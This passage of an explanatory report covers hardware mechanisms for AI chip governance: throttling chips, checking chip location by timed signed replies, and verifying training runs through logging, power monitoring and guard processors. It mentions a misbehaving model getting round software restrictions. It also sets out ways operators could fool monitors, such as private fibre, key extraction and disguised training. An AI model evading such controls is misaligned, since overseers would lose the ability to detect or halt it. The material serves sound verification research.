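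The external version only works in a data centre that lets inspectors in, so for smuggled chips the limit has to be inside the chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that networking limits would not detect diversion but would discourage it, since the buyer could not join the chips into a large cluster. Selling chips in fixed sets, as *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests, would have this effect. Honest buyers would need a way to replace a broken chip with one from outside the set, and the seller would have to stop smugglers from using that process to assemble larger sets.

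### Slowing a chip while it works

A third approach leaves the chip and its connections in place but makes AI models run slowly on command. In July 2026, Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University worked out how to do this in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They are mainly concerned with a model that misbehaves on an honest owner's machine. Such a model might get round software restrictions, and shutting down the whole chip would also stop other people's programs.

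They leave the arithmetic circuits alone and slow the supply of data to them. Each core of a graphics chip has a small memory of its own. All the cores share a larger one, the L2 cache, which keeps recently used data close at hand so that the cores don't have to wait for the much slower main memory. The design has four controls:

- It can close off part of the L2 cache, so that the chip has to fetch more from main memory.
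- It can hold each request to the cache for a set time.
- It can limit how often the cache sends data back.
- It can limit how many parts of a core's own memory are available at once.

All four adapt techniques that processors already use for other purposes. The largest would need about 10,700 one-bit storage circuits, a negligible addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

Ma and Forzani tested the controls in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The test programs performed the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work of running a language model, in sizes taken from DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They tested the two stages of answering a user separately. A model first reads the whole prompt at once, doing a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. It then writes the reply one token at a time, doing much less arithmetic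 on each piece and spending more time waiting for memory. The table shows how much speed each stage lost at the strongest setting, which cut the resource to an eighth or made the delay eight times as long.

| Control | Speed lost reading the prompt | Speed lost writing the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay for the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
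| Less access to each core's own memory | 63% | 17% |

An 80 percent loss means the work takes five times as long. No single control has a large effect on both stages, so slowing the whole process would require an operator to combine several controls. Most pairs add less than one might expect, because once one part of the memory system limits the speed, slowing another part makes little difference. The pattern was much the same when the researchers estimated the total time for the three models by adding up the times for their main operations.

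Switching one of the controls takes a single clock cycle. With two of them, the chip's speed settled at its new level within about 7,000 cycles. Shrinking the cache took about 80,000 cycles to have its full effect, because the old data stays usable until new data replaces it. The paper converts this to roughly 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles per second it is about 57 microseconds, nearly a thousand times shorter.

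Ma and Forzani also tested the controls on six other programs, from areas such as scientific computing and graphics. These programs slowed far less than the language models did. The main exception was a physics simulation that relies heavily on each core's own memory. Switching off some of the cores, a more obvious way to slow a chip, affected nearly all the programs.

This is good evidence that the controls can separate language models from some other kinds of software. Because the controls can't separate dangerous models from harmless ones, throttling a chip would also slow a translation service or a medical assistant running on it. The researchers tested only the running of finished models. The controls might also slow training, which relies on large matrix multiplications much as the reading stage does, but the paper doesn't show this. No one has built the controls into a real chip. Ma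 and Forzani expect them to work on newer designs, which use similar kinds of memory, though the size of the effect may change.

They also argue that a model could not recover much speed by rewriting its own software, because the programs they tested already adapt well to the hardware. It could run faster by switching to a smaller model, but that would reduce its abilities, which is the purpose of the throttling.

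The paper leaves open who or what should give the order. Detecting a misbehaving model from inside the chip would require advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The alternative is a signed order from an outside authority, but somebody could block it before it reached the chip. Ma and Forzani also assume that an attacker cannot alter the chip's circuits, even with physical access to it. They offer no defence against physical tampering comparable to Petrie's thousands of blocks.

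### Comparing the three

The mechanisms suit different problems, and their side effects fall on different people.

| | Embedded off-switch | Fixed Set | Dynamic throttling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | All work on the chip | Large training runs across many pods | Nothing completely; language models ran up to five times slower in simulation |
| Effect on smuggled chips | They stop when their licences run out | They still run finished models but are hard to combine | None unless the order reaches them |
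| Who else it harms | Every user, if a block or a renewal fails | Scientists and others who need fast links between many chips | Anyone else running AI models on the chip |
| Stage of development | A design on paper | External limits possible soon; limits inside the chip speculative | A simulation of one older chip |

For export controls, the off-switch is the strongest of the three because smuggled chips become useless once the licences stop. It also creates the greatest risk for lawful customers, who would depend on the regulator to keep their chips running. The Fixed Set would not affect most customers, who never need thousands of connected chips, but a smuggler could still sell access to finished models. Throttling is poorly suited to stopping smuggling and makes more sense in a data centre whose owner wants to slow a suspicious model and investigate it without cutting off other users.

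A designer could combine throttling with licences by making a chip run AI models slowly unless it has a valid licence. A missed renewal would then have little effect on other software. But a smuggled chip would still run AI models at perhaps a fifth of its full speed, compared with 1 percent under RAND's licensing scheme, and a smuggler could make up the difference by buying five times as many chips.

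## Checking where a chip is

A regulator can refuse licences to smuggled chips only if it knows which chips were smuggled, and the licensing cycle doesn't reveal that. The leading proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is close to the sender. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, worked out how to apply this to AI chips in its 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*. According to IAPS, the method is cheap, needs only new software and would help to enforce export controls, although a sophisticated adversary could sometimes cheat it. The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of location check.

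### Timing a signed reply

A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature on a fresh nonce means the message travelled to that chip and back in the measured time.

Neither leg of the trip can be shorter than the straight line between the two machines, which gives

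maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a chip's answer after 12 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,200 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or Ho Chi Minh City, but not in mainland China. Even Hainan, an island off China's south coast, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the limit rises to 3,000 km, which includes Hong Kong and Guangzhou. The chip may still be in Kuala Lumpur, but the measurement can't rule out China.

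The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because almost every source of error slows the reply. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by an advocacy group and a company that sells location technology, mentions cables that go round obstacles, congested networks and delays inside the data centre. The time the chip takes to compute its signature also counts. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit.

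IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York, which might travel 11,050 km even though the cities are 7,500 km apart. It also reports that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. By the formula, 356 milliseconds allows a distance of up to 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so that delay can't rule out any location.

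With several landmarks, each measurement gives a circle on the map, and the chip must lie inside all of them. One good measurement can be enough. If the round trip between the Singapore landmark and the chip takes 30 milliseconds because of a roundabout cable, a 5-millisecond round trip from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur still places the chip within 500 km of that city, and so outside China. Extra landmarks also help expose false data. Correct circles always overlap because they all contain the chip, so if two don't, either a landmark has reported a false time or someone has copied the chip's key.

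An unsigned memo with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors to describe how this would work in practice. Each landmark would take about 20 measurements and keep the fastest, which contains the least avoidable delay. Most AI chips can't run the exchange by themselves, so the server's main processor would relay the messages without ever holding a copy of the chip's key. The owner would also have to let the landmarks' messages through its firewall. The method therefore lets an owner prove roughly where its chips are, but a regulator can't use it to find them without the owner's help.

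### How close the landmark must be

A chip passes the check only if the circle does not reach the nearest restricted country. The table shows how quickly a chip in each of three places must respond to pass. The first two distances come from IAPS.

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Slowest acceptable reply, at fibre speed | Slowest acceptable reply, at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
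| Gdansk | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |

The last column matters because radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so an owner with a radio link could beat the fibre limit, but no signal can beat the vacuum limit. Honest owners would struggle to meet it, though. Bangkok is about 1,400 km from Singapore, so even a straight fibre would need 14 milliseconds for the round trip, and a chip in Bangkok could never pass the vacuum test using the Singapore landmark. After informal experiments with real network times, IAPS guessed that honest chips might fail that test more than half the time.

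Near a border, the landmark may have to be very close to the chip. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the Chip Security Act in the House, described an extreme version in a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. A trusted electronic module near the chips would send them a nonce, and the signed reply would have to arrive in under 10 microseconds. Light travels 3 km in that time, so a chip that replied in time would be within 1.5 km of the module. The chip would have to sign that fast, and someone would have to make sure nobody moved the module.

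IAPS thinks several landmarks per continent would be enough in regions far from China and Russia, such as the Americas and Africa, while parts of Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each large city. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS estimates 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. This is hard to reconcile with the summary of IAPS's own report, which puts the cost of setting up the scheme and maintaining it for several years at less than $1 million, an amount that would pay for fewer than 40 such landmarks for one year.

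### Cheating with delays

ASF and GeoComply claim that the laws of physics stop an owner from making a chip seem nearer to a server than it is. This is true if the system uses the speed of light in a vacuum as its limit, but not if it tries to draw smaller circles using measurements of how fast messages usually travel. The unsigned memo recommends a system of the second kind. Its landmarks would time messages to each other and work out, for each delay, a distance that about 95 percent of the measurements do not exceed.

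Suppose that on the ordinary internet, a chip that replies within 12 milliseconds is rarely more than 700 km away. A chip 1,100 km away could reply just as fast if its owner had a straight private cable, and the system would wrongly place it within 700 km. Such cables are easy to get. IAPS estimates that leasing a strand of unused fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. At $30,000 a chip, even the higher monthly figure is less than the price of four chips.

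Slowing the replies down is easier still. This only makes the circles bigger, so it can hide where a chip is but cannot make a chip in China appear to be elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that the possible locations might then cover the whole globe, which would itself look suspicious. IAPS suggests a fixed time limit, after which the regulator would assume the chip could be in a restricted country.

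Delayed replies do more damage when a system tries to estimate exactly where a chip is. IAPS cites research in which attackers moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. In other research it cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimate by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a method designed to keep working when some measurements are falsified. Export controls raise the easier question of whether the chip is outside a restricted country, and slower replies cannot produce a false "yes" to that.

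### The key has to stay in the chip

This method fails if the owner can extract the chip's private key. The owner could load the key onto an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur and send the chip to China. The computer would answer the landmarks quickly and with a valid signature, so the regulator would conclude that the chip had not moved.

Since each chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip. Petrie told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip's silicon, which makes it very difficult to remove. Nvidia likewise wrote in a technical post that the H100's root of trust, the part that the other security checks rely on, is on the chip. That makes extraction expensive, but a government laboratory might still succeed.

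One alternative is to recognise the chip by its physical quirks, which are harder to copy than a key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, identified chips this way with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies a rented chip from the pattern of tiny delays across its cores and ties the timed reply to that pattern. This method located a B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, to within 79 km, and an older V100, which was farther from the nearest landmark, to within 298 km. It suits owners who cooperate, and its guarantees are weaker than those of a protected key.

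The other option is to protect the key better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and a separate secure processor that handles the location checks. The chip could destroy itself if someone tried to extract the key. The paper estimates that development would take one to two years, and that mass production and fitting the enclosures to existing chips would take another year.

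### False alarms

An honest owner fails the check whenever its chips respond too slowly, and the evidence on how often this would happen is poor. IAPS's figure of more than half is a guess about the strictest version of the check. The unsigned memo gives no rate and says that accuracy in permitted countries still "requires empirical validation".

The memo proposes repeating the measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings continue. This should deal with congestion, which is temporary, but it won't help an owner whose messages always take a roundabout route, like those between Seoul and Shanghai. That owner needs a landmark with a more direct connection or a visit from an inspector.

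Smaller circles cause more false alarms. If each circle wrongly excludes the chip 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one of ten circles will exclude it about 40 percent of the time. The system therefore has to ignore a few circles that are inconsistent with the rest, which makes it slightly easier to fake a chip's location.

Investigators may have less work than you would expect from these numbers, because chips in one data centre usually share its connections. If 10,000 chips fail the location check because of the same slow link, investigators only need to visit one building.

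A missing reply is harder to interpret than a slow one. A chip that doesn't reply might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage, or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet. IAPS wants a central registry of chips and their declared locations, which would show which chips should be replying. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) acknowledge in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that even then, the check can't locate chips between export and installation. This is a serious weakness, because smugglers often divert chips in transit. Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that the shell companies that import the chips disappear. Investigators may therefore have nobody to question by the time a missing reply looks suspicious.

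### Satellites, inspectors and return requests

Satellite positioning such as GPS is far more precise, with errors of about 3 to 100 metres. But its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and IAPS cites researchers who spent about $200 building a device to fake them. The unsigned memo suggests that satellite signals with digital signatures could help at sites near a border, where timing is least useful. The owner would have to install an antenna, and IAPS warns that an attacker might be able to record and replay even protected signals.

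Avellar and Grunewald compare the timing method with other checks that the US government could introduce in about a year:

| Method | Their rating of its effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Forged papers and obscure company structures |
| On-site inspection | High | Expensive, and the owner can stage it |
| Remote video | Medium | Faked footage, including AI-generated video |
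| Random return requests | High | Needs a chip registry, and trained staff to receive the chips |
| Timing signed replies | High | Works only once the chip is installed and online |

The "high" rating for timing is a forecast, because the same table lists the method as novel and not yet used for export controls.

Under a return request, the government would choose chips at random by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If an owner has secretly sold 30 percent of its chips, a request for ten chips has a 97 percent chance of including at least one that is missing. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so taking out a few more should not disrupt them much.

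Inspectors can check a warehouse, where timing checks don't work, but they only see what is there that day. ASF and GeoComply cite a report by The Information that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Nvidia chips from data centres in other countries, which were dismantled and shipped to China after passing inspection. Regular timing checks would have shown that those chips had stopped responding. Avellar and Grunewald propose running timing checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. After the Super Micro case, they also want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works.

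### The demonstrations on H100s

Supporters of location verification often say that it already works on Nvidia's H100, but the published accounts give few details. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but "rudimentary" prototype. Transformer adds that the demonstration's landmarks were servers from Google Cloud Run, which rents out computing by the second. This suggests that a verifier could rent landmarks instead of building them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that working prototypes exist and that the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km), but not whether the prototypes achieved that accuracy. None of the three accounts says who ran the tests, how many chips were involved or how accurately the tests located them.

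The H100 work is evidence that the chip can take part in a timed exchange, but not much more. We can't tell from it how the method would perform against an owner trying to cheat, or how many honest data centres would fail the check.

Research on ordinary internet addresses offers better evidence of accuracy. Sheng and colleagues report locating them to within 100 km across much of the area they tested. According to the unsigned memo, they used 450 landmarks in the United States, and another group reached similar accuracy in Europe with 80. These results are encouraging for telling whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but the United States and Europe have excellent networks. Networks may be worse along smuggling routes, so a regulator would have to test the method again there.

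### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, the tool that Huang described to the senators. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and that, by Nvidia's count, it monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs in November 2026. That is about as many chips as one leading AI developer might use. The tool was optional until that month, when Nvidia announced it would require some foreign cloud companies to use it.

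Nvidia's location software appears to be the product that Reuters described before its release. According to TechInformed's summary of the Reuters report, customers install the program on their own servers. It collects telemetry (routine measurements of how the chips are running), and Nvidia estimates the location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that customers can monitor things such as power use, overheating, faulty links and software settings. It compares the accuracy of the location estimate to that of ordinary IP geolocation, which websites use to guess a visitor's location from their internet address. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes the estimate as an indication of the country a chip is in.

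Fleet Intelligence can also check cryptographically that a GPU is genuine and unaltered, and Nvidia has released it as open source, according to Martin. Publishing the code should reassure customers who worry about what the program sends to Nvidia. But customers can also modify the code on their own servers, so a location report is trustworthy only if it relies on a signature from the chip.

Nvidia says that the tool's data is read-only and that the system doesn't disable hardware remotely, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. The tool also can't find a chip whose owner never installs the program, and a buyer in China has good reason not to install it. If a chip is smuggled, the tool can at most show that it has disappeared from the data centre that used to report it. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites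 to check that its products are still there.

An independent attempt to defeat such a system would be more informative than anything its maker can publish. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans for one, but it would test Lucid's own verification technology, not Nvidia's. A government-funded institute would write the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and would try to fake signed statements, tamper with the hardware and route network traffic through hidden channels. To pass, the system would have to detect when someone moved the GPUs without permission. Lucid says the results will be published even if they are negative.

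## Checking what a training run did

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is using it or for what. A data centre could break the BIS limit on renting chips to Chinese firms, for example, and still pass every location check. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue that a regulator needs to know what chips are doing as well as who owns them and where they are.

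An inspector would mainly want to know how large a training run was, whether the developer declared it, and whether it followed the rules. A rule might limit the total FLOP, forbid certain training data (such as code for cyberattacks), or set a ceiling on the model's scores in tests of dangerous abilities. An inspector can estimate the FLOP from reliable hardware figures alone. To check a rule about data, the inspector needs evidence about the training data, which developers keep secret.

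Undeclared runs are the hardest to check for, because a good record can prove that a declared run took place, but proving that there were no others requires an account of every chip the developer has.

### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme that tries to do both. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) He assumes that the developer might break a rule, but only if it could still appear to comply. The scheme has five steps:

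1. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work and copies the model's weights, or parameters, from the chip's memory to the developer's storage. It also computes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the copied numbers changes. The chip keeps the hash or sends a signed copy to a server that the inspector trusts.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, with the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the model from various points in the run. It gives the inspector only hashes of this record.
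3. The inspector picks chips at random from a registry and checks each one's serial number, its log of hashes and whether anyone has tampered with it.
4. For each hash in the log, the developer must identify the training record that produced it.
5. On a separate cluster that both sides trust, they re-run short segments of the training to check that the record really leads to the weights the chip logged. They can also use this cluster to check whether the run followed the rules.

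The pauses have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could put harmless weights in memory just before each one. One chip holds only part of a large model, but that part has millions or billions of weights, and a different training run would almost certainly not produce the same ones. A single fingerprint can therefore tie a chip to one training run.

Like Petrie's licences, the scheme needs firmware verification and rollback protection. The firmware must also find the weights in the chip's memory and distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations. Shavit had no reliable way to make that distinction, so he would exempt some chips from logging. His guarantee then covers only the chips that the developer allows the inspector to monitor.

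### How many chips to inspect

The inspector needs to find only one chip that took part in a hidden run. If a share p of the chips took part and the inspector picks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a company has a million chips and secretly uses 100,000 of them, so that p is 0.1. Each chip the inspector picks has a 90 percent chance of being innocent. The chance that ten are all innocent is 0.9^10, or 35 percent, so ten inspections catch the company 65 percent of the time. More inspections quickly improve the odds, unless the share is very small:

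| Share of chips in the hidden run | Inspections for a 90% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The number of inspections needed depends on the share of chips that took part in the run, so a company with 10 million chips needs no more inspections than one with a million if the share is the same. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so finding it takes more inspections. Shavit calculates how many for H100s running at full speed for a year, with a 90 percent chance of detection. To detect a run of about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, an inspector would have to check 771 chips a year if the developer had 100,000, and about 77,000 if the search covered 10 million chips worldwide. By the same method, detecting a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take only about 2,500 inspections a year among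 the 10 million.

Shavit assumes that an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, looking for the larger run would take three inspectors, and looking for the smaller one would take nearly 80. Faster chips make runs harder to detect because each run needs fewer of them. If chips were three times as fast, Shavit estimates that the smaller run would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

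His full formula also allows for chips that took part but logged nothing. If a chip logs its weights once every ten days on average, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 days is

1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) ≈ 0.95.

The inspector multiplies p by this figure, which raises the number of inspections in the first row of the table from 22 to 24. Shavit also checked whether a developer could avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Doing so lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, because a longer run goes through more rounds of inspection.

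A fingerprint from early in a run doesn't prove that the run exceeded the legal limit, since the developer might have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs of at least twice the limit. A regulator could compensate by searching for runs half as large, but this would roughly double the number of inspections.

These numbers hold only if the inspector chooses at random from a complete list of chips. If a developer uses only 20,000 chips that are missing from the registry, none of the listed chips will have been used in the run, and no number of inspections will find it. Chips smuggled into China would be missing from the registry. Many older chips also lack the security features that the scheme needs. The developer must not be able to swap or wipe a chip after learning that the inspector has chosen it, and the inspector must be able to recognise a chip that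 was used in the run. An inspector who fails to recognise half of those chips needs about twice as many inspections.

### Re-running part of the training

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original. Shavit instead builds on Proof-of-Learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The inspector picks two consecutive saved copies of the model, starts from the earlier one, and repeats only the training between them. The result never matches the later copy exactly, because tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic build up. The inspector therefore has to accept a close match, which makes some cheating possible.

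Even a partial check of a very large run is expensive. The run in the Fixed Set example uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a trillion-parameter model over a million steps. If the developer saves the model every 1,000 steps, the run divides into 1,000 segments and the saved models take up at least 2,000 terabytes. Repeating ten segments takes 1 percent of the original computing, which would occupy a trusted cluster of 10,000 H100s for about nine days. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $300 million. If 5 percent of the segments were false, ten random checks would have a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require checking 45 segments, which would take about 39 days.

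The check also may not expose a skilled forgery. Researchers have published attacks on Proof-of-Learning, and Shavit's inspector faces a stronger opponent, who knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on faking it than the run cost. Shavit left finding a provably secure method to future work, and Ansari still classed proof of training as needing research in April 2026.

A developer might try to pass off one long training run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could be presented as 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP. As a partial defence, Shavit would make every run start from random weights that the inspector can reproduce. He would also have the chips log a hash of the settings and training data before the run begins, so that the developer could not choose them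 afterwards to fit the weights. Logging the data in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and much of the data is generated during training.

The scheme protects trade secrets fairly well. The inspector sees serial numbers, hashes and some basic information about the run. The weights and data go only into the trusted cluster, which has no outside connection or permanent storage and reports whether the run passed.

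### Attestation from a protected mode

Some processors have a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, in which even the machine's owner can't read or change a running program. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program that ran. Nvidia sells this feature in the H100 under the name confidential computing, and customers who rent chips use it to keep their models and data secret from the cloud company.

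A developer could run an agreed program on its model and send an inspector the signed result, for instance that the model passed a safety test. The inspector would learn the result and which program produced it without seeing the model's weights. According to Ansari, such programs might also prove that a training run stayed under a FLOP limit or did not use a banned dataset. But he cites an assessment that detailed checks of this kind were not yet possible without looking at the customer's code or data.

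Size and security are both obstacles. Relying on a 2025 report, Ansari writes that the protected mode on GPUs did not yet cover work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would. A feature limited to one chip could attest a small test but not a training run on 100,000 chips. Researchers have also repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's protected mode for ordinary processors, and according to the RAND report on hardware-enabled mechanisms, the H100's features do not protect the working of the GPU from physical attack.

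A developer also chooses what to run in the protected mode, so a signed statement about one run is no evidence that the developer's other chips were idle.

### Recognising training from its power use

Training repeats the same steps many times. The chips make predictions, work out how to correct the model's parameters, which takes about twice as much computing, and then briefly update them. A model that is answering users only makes predictions. This difference affects how much power a chip draws from moment to moment, so an inspector may be able to recognise training without seeing any code or data.

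In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such methods against people trying to fool them. Researchers have since published several tests. Rahman and Tajdari recorded, once a second, nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then disguised training in 20 different ways. Against disguises that were new to the software, accuracy averaged 92.2 percent but fell to 43 percent in the hardest case. The method also needs accurate readings, and an owner who controls the reporting software could send false ones unless the hardware prevents it.

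In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100. The inspector would own the probe, so the operator could not edit its readings. Using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. Their software detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time, even without earlier examples of that disguise. It detected the fourth, which mixed small updates into ordinary inference, only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 percent.

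*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so nobody has to predict how a cheat might disguise training. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among declared inference on one H200, and the monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours without hidden training. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, and this one came while the chip was idle, but an inspector clearly could not investigate each alarm separately.

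The monitor depends on a recording of honest work. If the recording leaves out something the operator is allowed to do, the monitor's alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the operator does it, and the inspector will notice. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm when the operator trains again. Kimpson's model also had only 168 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example.

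Putting a probe on every chip would be a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) investigated whether a single meter on a data centre's electricity supply could detect training instead. In a large training run, all the chips compute and then exchange results, so their combined power use rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Only one of eight disguises worked well, hiding training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. With a whole day of readings, the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale training tests, that disguise also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent.

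Those numbers are encouraging, but the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a regular cycle can produce meter readings that resemble training. The method also can't identify the model. The time the chips spent training gives an upper limit on the size of a run, but the inspector still has to find out whether the developer declared the run and whether it was legal.

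Power readings reveal much less than a copy of the training data would, but a fast probe may still reveal more than a developer would like. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure and weights of models from physical signals. Their own method worked nearly as well with only one in every 256 measurements, so a slower, less intrusive probe may be enough.

### Taps on the links between chips

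A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. In the Fixed Set example, every pod of 128 chips sent 4 terabytes after each training step. Pods that run finished models separately have little reason to exchange that much, so the amount and timing of the traffic could reveal a large run. Ansari reports that software using network traffic, power and other readings identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to hide it. A developer could try to hide training by sending dummy traffic or exchanging results less often.

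Copying the contents would give stronger evidence, since an inspector could compare them with what the training record should have produced. But a million steps at 4 terabytes each would come to 4 million terabytes for every pod, so the tap would have to keep hashes or short samples. The tap would also expose far more of the developer's secrets than a power meter does, because corrections to the model's parameters pass through those cables. If the developer encrypts the traffic, an inspector without the key can learn only its volume and timing.

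Kimpson and colleagues list taps as one of the methods that require trusting hardware the operator controls. Inspectors could supply their own taps, but they would still have to check that no traffic bypassed the taps through other cables.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links could also help the inspector verify which chips are connected in a cluster. If only chips with the right keys could join, a trustworthy record of the keys would show how many chips worked together, and so how large the run could have been. The encryption would also help prevent theft of the model.

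### A guard processor beside the chip

The most ambitious design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts a second processor, called the guarantee processor, beside the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a tamper-proof enclosure that would hold both processors and the chip's memory. The guarantee processor would monitor the data going in and out, count the FLOP, hash the training data and sign reports for the inspector. It could also enforce rules, such as requiring a licence for a large run. The design is flexible because the rules are in software, which an authorised party could update without replacing the chip.

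Unlike ordinary attestation, this design could rule out a hidden run on a chip, provided that the processor counts all of the chip's operations and the declared work accounts for all of them. The developer would reveal the signed totals and hashes but could keep its data and weights private. As in Shavit's scheme, the proof would not cover chips outside the system.

Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the chip's private key and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. The designers would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, but a licence rule in that processor would still be an off-switch.

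*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what the guarantee processor needs, including enough speed to run the checks, a reliable clock for rules that depend on time, and its own protection in case an attacker gets through the enclosure. In some versions it must also encrypt the chip's traffic. An H100's links to other chips can carry 900 gigabytes a second, according to Shavit, and a guarantee processor that couldn't keep up would slow training. Ansari found nothing published on how much speed the chip would lose.

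The enclosure may be the hardest part for rival governments to trust. They could check the firmware and the processor's logical design for errors, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that physical defences are much harder to verify and that existing ones may not be good enough. Someone could also compromise the devices at the factory, or secretly make powerful chips without them. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to have weaker security and say that strong physical protection could take several years.

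### What is ready to use

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The table lists his ratings for the methods in this section and what has happened since.

| Method | What it can prove | What the developer reveals | Stage in late 2026 | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
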